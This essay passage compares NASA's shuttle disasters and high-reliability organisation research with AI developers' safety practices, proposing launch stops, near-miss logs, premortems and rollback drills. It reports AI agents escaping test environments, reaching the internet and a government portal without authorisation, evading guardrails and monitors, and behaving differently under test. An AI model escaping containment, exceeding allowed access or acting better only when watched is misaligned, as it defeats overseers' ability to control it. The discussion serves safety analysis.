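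Normalisation can be hard to tell from ordinary learning, because engineers should learn from successful flights. One test is how much evidence of safety a run of successes provides. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules. But a shuttle with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster on every flight would get through 24 flights about 62% of the time, and even at 1 in 10 it would do so about 8% of the time. Another test is whether anybody can explain the damage. NASA's engineers knew what was happening to the seals but never fully understood why, so they had little basis for predicting how much worse it could get.

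Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Foam had hit shuttles for years, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. A large piece had caused damage in October 2002, but managers postponed the deadline for dealing with the problem until after Columbia's flight. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, and again all seven people on board died.

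The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA was again behind schedule and short of money, and had again cut its safety staff. Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing had to show a "mandatory need" for them, although they needed the photographs to find out whether there was any danger. They relied instead on a computer model, which they used far outside its validated range. Safety representatives attended the meetings this time, but they only listened and agreed. When the leader of the mission's management team asked whether anyone had anything to add, the worried engineers kept quiet.

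The Challenger discussion took a few hours and followed a strict hierarchy, whereas dozens of engineers discussed the Columbia foam strike for days, forming groups and exchanging emails on their own initiative. High-reliability researchers recommend something close to this, but it did not help because the engineers had no way to make the managers act on their concerns.

The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker support for her theory than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The facts about Columbia are well documented, but Vaughan supplied the interpretation of both disasters.

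### Did the practices make these organisations safe?

The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records and looked for what they had in common. This is a sensible way to find ideas, but it doesn't test them well because organisations that have disasters may do the same things. For example, Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that hates to admit it isn't ready, and investigators blamed the same attitude at NASA for both shuttle accidents.

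The good records are also open to dispute. Dulac and colleagues write that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other hazardous activities. The figure of one in a million can still be right, because most of what can go wrong in a landing has nothing to do with the engine settings, but the most famous example of high reliability is then reliable only in certain respects. *Organizing for Reliability* also points out that the researchers studied parts of organisations rather than whole ones. A ship that is good at operating aircraft may be worse at other things. The Enterprise ran aground off San Diego in the 1980s, and Roberts thought that its navigation bridge would have benefited from the flight deck's rules about speaking up.

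Another problem is that people sometimes stop calling an organisation highly reliable after it has an accident. In 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it, killing nine people. Crew members whose job was to question their commander had not done so. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) described the submarine as having gone from a high-reliability to a low-reliability organisation within hours. That may be true, but if an organisation counts as highly reliable only until it has an accident, no accident can be evidence against the theory.

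The practices may depend on unusual conditions. Leveson and colleagues note that the people in these organisations understood their technology almost completely, that it changed slowly, and that a carrier on exercise can cancel a flight without losing much. Rochlin and colleagues stressed how unstable life on a carrier is, but they were mainly describing crew turnover, which can be constant while the aircraft and the deck stay much the same.

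### What happened when hospitals copied them

Hospitals have tried hardest to spread the five principles, aiming to reduce medication errors, injuries to staff and other harm (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026, *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*). In principle, this allows a better test, because researchers can compare hospitals before and after adopting the principles, or with one another.

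The results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. According to PSNet, few studies report the effect on patients. It describes a regional health system in Canada that had fewer falls, pressure injuries and infections a year after adopting a five-point plan. One of the best-known results comes from Cincinnati Children's Hospital, which trained its staff to prevent errors and learn from them. Stephen Muething and colleagues reported in 2012 that serious safety events there fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for outpatient work. In 2017, Anne Lyren and colleagues reported a 32% fall in such events across 33 children's hospitals that worked together on similar methods.

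Neither study had a control group, so other changes in medicine could explain part of the improvement. Evidence from English intensive care units makes this a serious possibility. These units adopted an American programme against bloodstream infections that combined technical measures with work on safety culture. They joined in stages, so researchers could compare units that had started with units that had not. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use. But infections were also falling in units that had not yet started, and the researchers concluded in 2013 that most of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend.

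Hospitals also adopt several measures at once, so a good result would not show which of them worked. Hospitals may also differ too much from the organisations that inspired the principles. Roberts (2018), one of the original Berkeley researchers, and her co-authors warned that large, integrated health systems will probably work very differently from the classic cases.

Better trials could settle whether these practices reduce common kinds of harm, such as falls and infections, but catastrophes are so rare that trials could hardly do the same for them. Suppose a type of organisation has one disaster in every 1,000 years of operation, and the practices halve this rate. Researchers would need to observe nearly 50,000 years of operation with the practices, and as many without them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

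## Whether high-reliability practices fit AI developers

In 2018, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied this research to organisations that use AI in dangerous work. He argued that the people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organisation, so the system should help detect anomalies and near misses. He also argued that an organisation that cannot meet this standard should not use AI for high-risk work.

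It is less clear that high-reliability practices fit AI developers, because an aircraft carrier's crew does roughly the same job every day, while a developer's staff are trying to make something that has not existed before.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026, and on October 3 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

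Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". As models become more capable, the failures become more serious, and a company may not be able to learn from the worst ones. Headlines reported his conclusion as "the time for trial and error is over", but his essay made it conditional, starting the sentence with "If this is the situation".

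He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Mint quotes him calling two changes urgent. The first is for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. The second is for researchers to develop new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. The second is a much larger demand because nobody knows how long the science would take, whereas a company can hire nuclear safety engineers next month.

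OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

OpenAI could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved five days before Robinson's essay appeared. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes that delay to concerns OpenAI's own researchers raised. But Robinson objected less to speed than to a habit of solving problems as they arise, and the training pauses partly support him. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that both pauses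 came after agents had escaped from test systems, and that the second was necessary because upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient.

Robinson saw OpenAI's launches up close, so his essay is good evidence of how hurried they felt. It is weaker evidence that nuclear practices would help, because writing safety reports gave him no chance to try them.

### What developers can learn only from use

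OpenAI's public defence of learning from use is brief. *Safety at every step* says the company uses real-world feedback to make its AI safer and more helpful. The case for learning from use is stronger than that sentence suggests.

Suppose Heron gives dangerous medical advice in one in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. A million conversations with customers would produce about ten examples, perhaps in a single day. Customers also do things testers would not think of, which is partly why Anthropic and OpenAI both found, during internal use, serious misbehaviour that their tests had missed.

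Waiting to release a model also carries risk. A developer that releases a year of improvements at once will find it harder to trace a fault to its cause than one that releases them in small steps, which are also easier to understand and undo. The public will also have had no practice with the versions in between.

All this depends on somebody noticing the failure while it is still small. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update, although it could not undo the bad advice. If a customer quietly uses Heron to design a weapon, the developer may learn of it only after an attack. The risk also accumulates over repeated launches. A company that made 12 launches, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, would have about an 11% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

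Aviation and nuclear power also learned by trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that their procedures came from disasters that killed thousands of people. Those industries could keep learning because no single crash or meltdown was bad enough to stop them. Robinson, the former employee in the title, thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any meltdown. Someone who considers such a loss very unlikely has far less reason to give up iterative deployment, and this disagreement about the worst case probably matters more than any about company culture.

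A developer can use a limited release to find common, mild faults and still demand evidence before release about rare, irreversible ones. However, the escapes that Robinson cited happened during training and testing, so slower launches would not have prevented them.

### How far an AI developer resembles a reactor or an airport

A carrier crew learns within seconds whether a landing went well, but an AI developer may never learn whether a launch was harmless only by luck. Developers do have many near misses, though. *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) describes models escaping from sealed test environments, getting round guardrails and hijacking websites. Most of these incidents had caused no real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. According to Asianet Newsable,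 Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of test runs. Staff can study an event that common, whereas reactor operators can rarely study their worst faults.

A nuclear plant may run for decades on one design, but Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November. A checklist of known faults soon goes out of date at that pace. A rule about who may stop a launch lasts longer because it does not depend on how the model works.

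Redundancy, the practice Robinson stressed most, does depend on how the model works. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the second has a 10% chance of failing whenever the first does, both fail once in 1,000. Engineers can estimate this overlap for pumps and valves, but they know much less about how to estimate it for a model that searches for a way around each obstacle.

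OpenAI had layers of protection on September 20, when a model in training reached a public chatbot. According to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did catch this escape, but OpenAI then found others that its monitors had underrated. The automatic stop also failed. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent this kind of access. Robinson wanted this kind of redundancy, though the blocks cover a route that OpenAI already knows about.

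The comparison is weakest for testing. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a reactor does not run more safely because an inspector is watching. Robinson also raised this danger, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. A developer that copied a nuclear inspection exactly could get a clean result that meant little, so it would also need to monitor the model in real use.

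Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars may be a closer match. Like AI developers, they build new things under competitive pressure, and a serious fault can ruin a project. Chip designers commonly have a separate verification team to find faults before manufacture, and a self-driving car company can start with a few streets in good weather. Unlike AI developers, though, these companies don't have to deal with a product that might recognise a test.

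### Authority to stop a launch

If a tester can stop a launch, a manager cannot ignore her warning or fail to pass it on. The power to stop a launch might have changed the decision on GPT-4o, where uneasy testers could only advise. No AI developer is known to give ordinary employees this power.

OpenAI introduced a similar system for research, called Control Room, in November 2026. Either a researcher or a monitoring program can use it to stop a job. Each job has an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job is still authorised. Once the authorisation is withdrawn, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, the software refuses every request, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

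OpenAI's 35-second kill switch looks like a real improvement. In the September escape, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. However, the 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to act. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

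The main objection to letting every employee stop a launch is the risk of false alarms. If 200 employees each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a sound launch, they would stop about 87% of sound launches. An aircraft carrier can tolerate false alarms because the jet flies round and tries again. A developer could make them less disruptive by limiting each stop to two days and requiring the chief executive to answer the objection in writing before the launch goes ahead. Delaying an unreleased model is also nearly always safe, unlike stopping a landing at a busy airport. The evidence for the practice comes mostly from observing organisations that already had good records.

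### Near-miss reporting

A shared record of near misses would help most when several people have each seen only some of the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff missed several such signs before the Hugging Face breach. Those who resumed the tests in July might have decided differently if they could have looked up what colleagues had seen in May.

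American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. No AI developer is known to take part in a similar scheme, although OpenAI has begun a review lasting several months and has notified dozens of outside organisations affected by its agents.

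That review shows how long it can take to discover and disclose incidents without routine reporting. On June 18, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, and told the government 30 days after that, on September 10.

Staff also have to record near misses correctly. Mediafax reports that OpenAI sometimes treated an escape attempt as a failure because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached services outside the sealed environment. For safety purposes, such an attempt has succeeded, so a useful incident form would record what the model reached before recording whether it found the information.

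Researchers have not shown that incident reporting prevents catastrophes. It still fits AI developers well, because they have many incidents to learn from and can store complete records of what a model did.

### Recorded dissent

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a draft document can submit a formal objection. Managers have to respond in writing, and the objection stays with the file. An AI developer could handle objections to a recommendation to launch a model the same way.

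Publishing signed objections would catch errors in which a summary hides a disagreement. If Anthropic had attached them to its February risk report, for example, readers would have seen any doubts that remained after the Opus 4.6 survey. Signed objections would also help later critics, because readers could compare a person's criticism with what that person thought at the time of each launch. Robinson, for example, wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in OpenAI's thinking but that the pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware.

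No developer is known to publish signed objections to its launches, and Anthropic's anonymous channel is for reporting breaches of policy. The best evidence for hearing real dissenters comes from laboratory experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001. People who faced a sincere dissenter produced more original ideas than people who faced someone playing devil's advocate. This is only indirect evidence that hearing dissenters would make launches safer, but doing so takes little effort.

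### Imagining the failure beforehand

The psychologist Gary Klein devised an exercise called the premortem. Before Heron's launch, the team would imagine that a year has passed and the launch has gone terribly wrong. Each person would privately write down why, and the group would compare the explanations. One engineer might write that a customer left Heron running overnight, which the one-hour tests did not cover.

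Imagining a failed launch is meant to find hazards that a safety case leaves out, and it lets people be pessimistic without seeming disloyal. In a related practice, OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should not be able to reach. OpenAI does not appear to require staff to imagine a failed launch, and no other major developer is known to do so.

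In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment did not show that they found the faults that would have mattered. It is still worth spending an hour on a premortem before each launch for a chance of finding one.

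### Rehearsed rollback

A rollback returns users to an earlier version of a model. Rehearsing rollbacks limits how long the damage from a bad launch lasts, though it does not prevent the launch. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, restoring the old version took about 24 hours.

After a service outage, OpenAI wrote that recovery had been slower because it lacked emergency tools for restoring network connections, and that it was planning regular disaster-recovery drills. Those drills would prepare it for computers that stop working, but no developer is known to rehearse withdrawing a model that works but behaves badly.

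Heron's developer could practise a rollback outside an emergency by moving 1% of its users back to the previous model and timing how long it takes. The September escape is a good argument for such drills, because OpenAI's staff learned only during the emergency that their automatic stop did not work. A drill might have revealed this earlier. But a rollback cannot recover answers that customers have already saved, and a developer cannot roll back copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

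### Protected testing time

Some faults take a long time to appear. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its 2024 launch, while The Washington Post reported a week. Suppose a fault takes testers 60 days to find on average, and they have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would have a 14% chance of finding it within nine days, 63% within 60 days and 95% within six months.

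OpenAI has recently made training runs wait for safety standards to be met, rather than for a fixed period. Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that staff whose runs fell short of new standards would have to wait until the runs met them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is better than a fixed period if the standards cover the right dangers. A minimum period also gives testers a chance to find dangers that the standards miss. It should restart when engineers make a substantial change, or testers may spend most of it on a version that nobody will release.

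A long hold creates pressure inside the company, because engineers with nothing to do will want it to end and may leave for a competitor. Managers can reduce this pressure by planning other work for them in advance, but they can do much less about competitors. No good study shows how much testing time an AI model needs, and the right amount will vary with the size of the change.

### What one company can do alone

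People who think a check is pointless learn to bypass it, and each harmless shortcut makes the next one seem more normal. A developer that copied a nuclear plant's whole rulebook could therefore add a lot of paperwork without gaining much protection. It would do better to start with a few practices that take little effort and whose purpose the staff can see.

| Practice | What one developer could start now | What needs a slower pace or outside enforcement |
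|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop a launch | A two-day stop for any tester, which ends only with a written answer | A stop that the chief executive cannot lift |
| Near-miss reporting | One searchable log for all teams | Reports to an independent body, with legal protection for the people who make them |
| Recorded dissent | Signed objections attached to the launch file | Automatic copies to a regulator |
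| Imagining the failure | An hour-long exercise before each launch | Nothing |
| Rehearsed rollback | Regular drills with a small share of users | Nothing, for models on the developer's own servers |
| Protected testing time | A minimum of a few weeks that only the board can shorten | A minimum of several months that also binds competitors |

The last row is the hardest for one company to manage alone. In a proposal reported on December 1, OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. It wants shared rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed capability limits. It left open where the first limit should be and how a developer would pass the safeguards check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

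American nuclear operators faced a similar problem after Three Mile Island, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. A government regulator could also close a plant. The AI companies that met at the White House in September promised internal controls and outside assessments as an alternative to government rules. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "distraction" and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies could face for rogue agents. Liability may make a company more careful about harms that a court can trace to the company and that the company could afford to pay for. It gives much less protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody able to sue.
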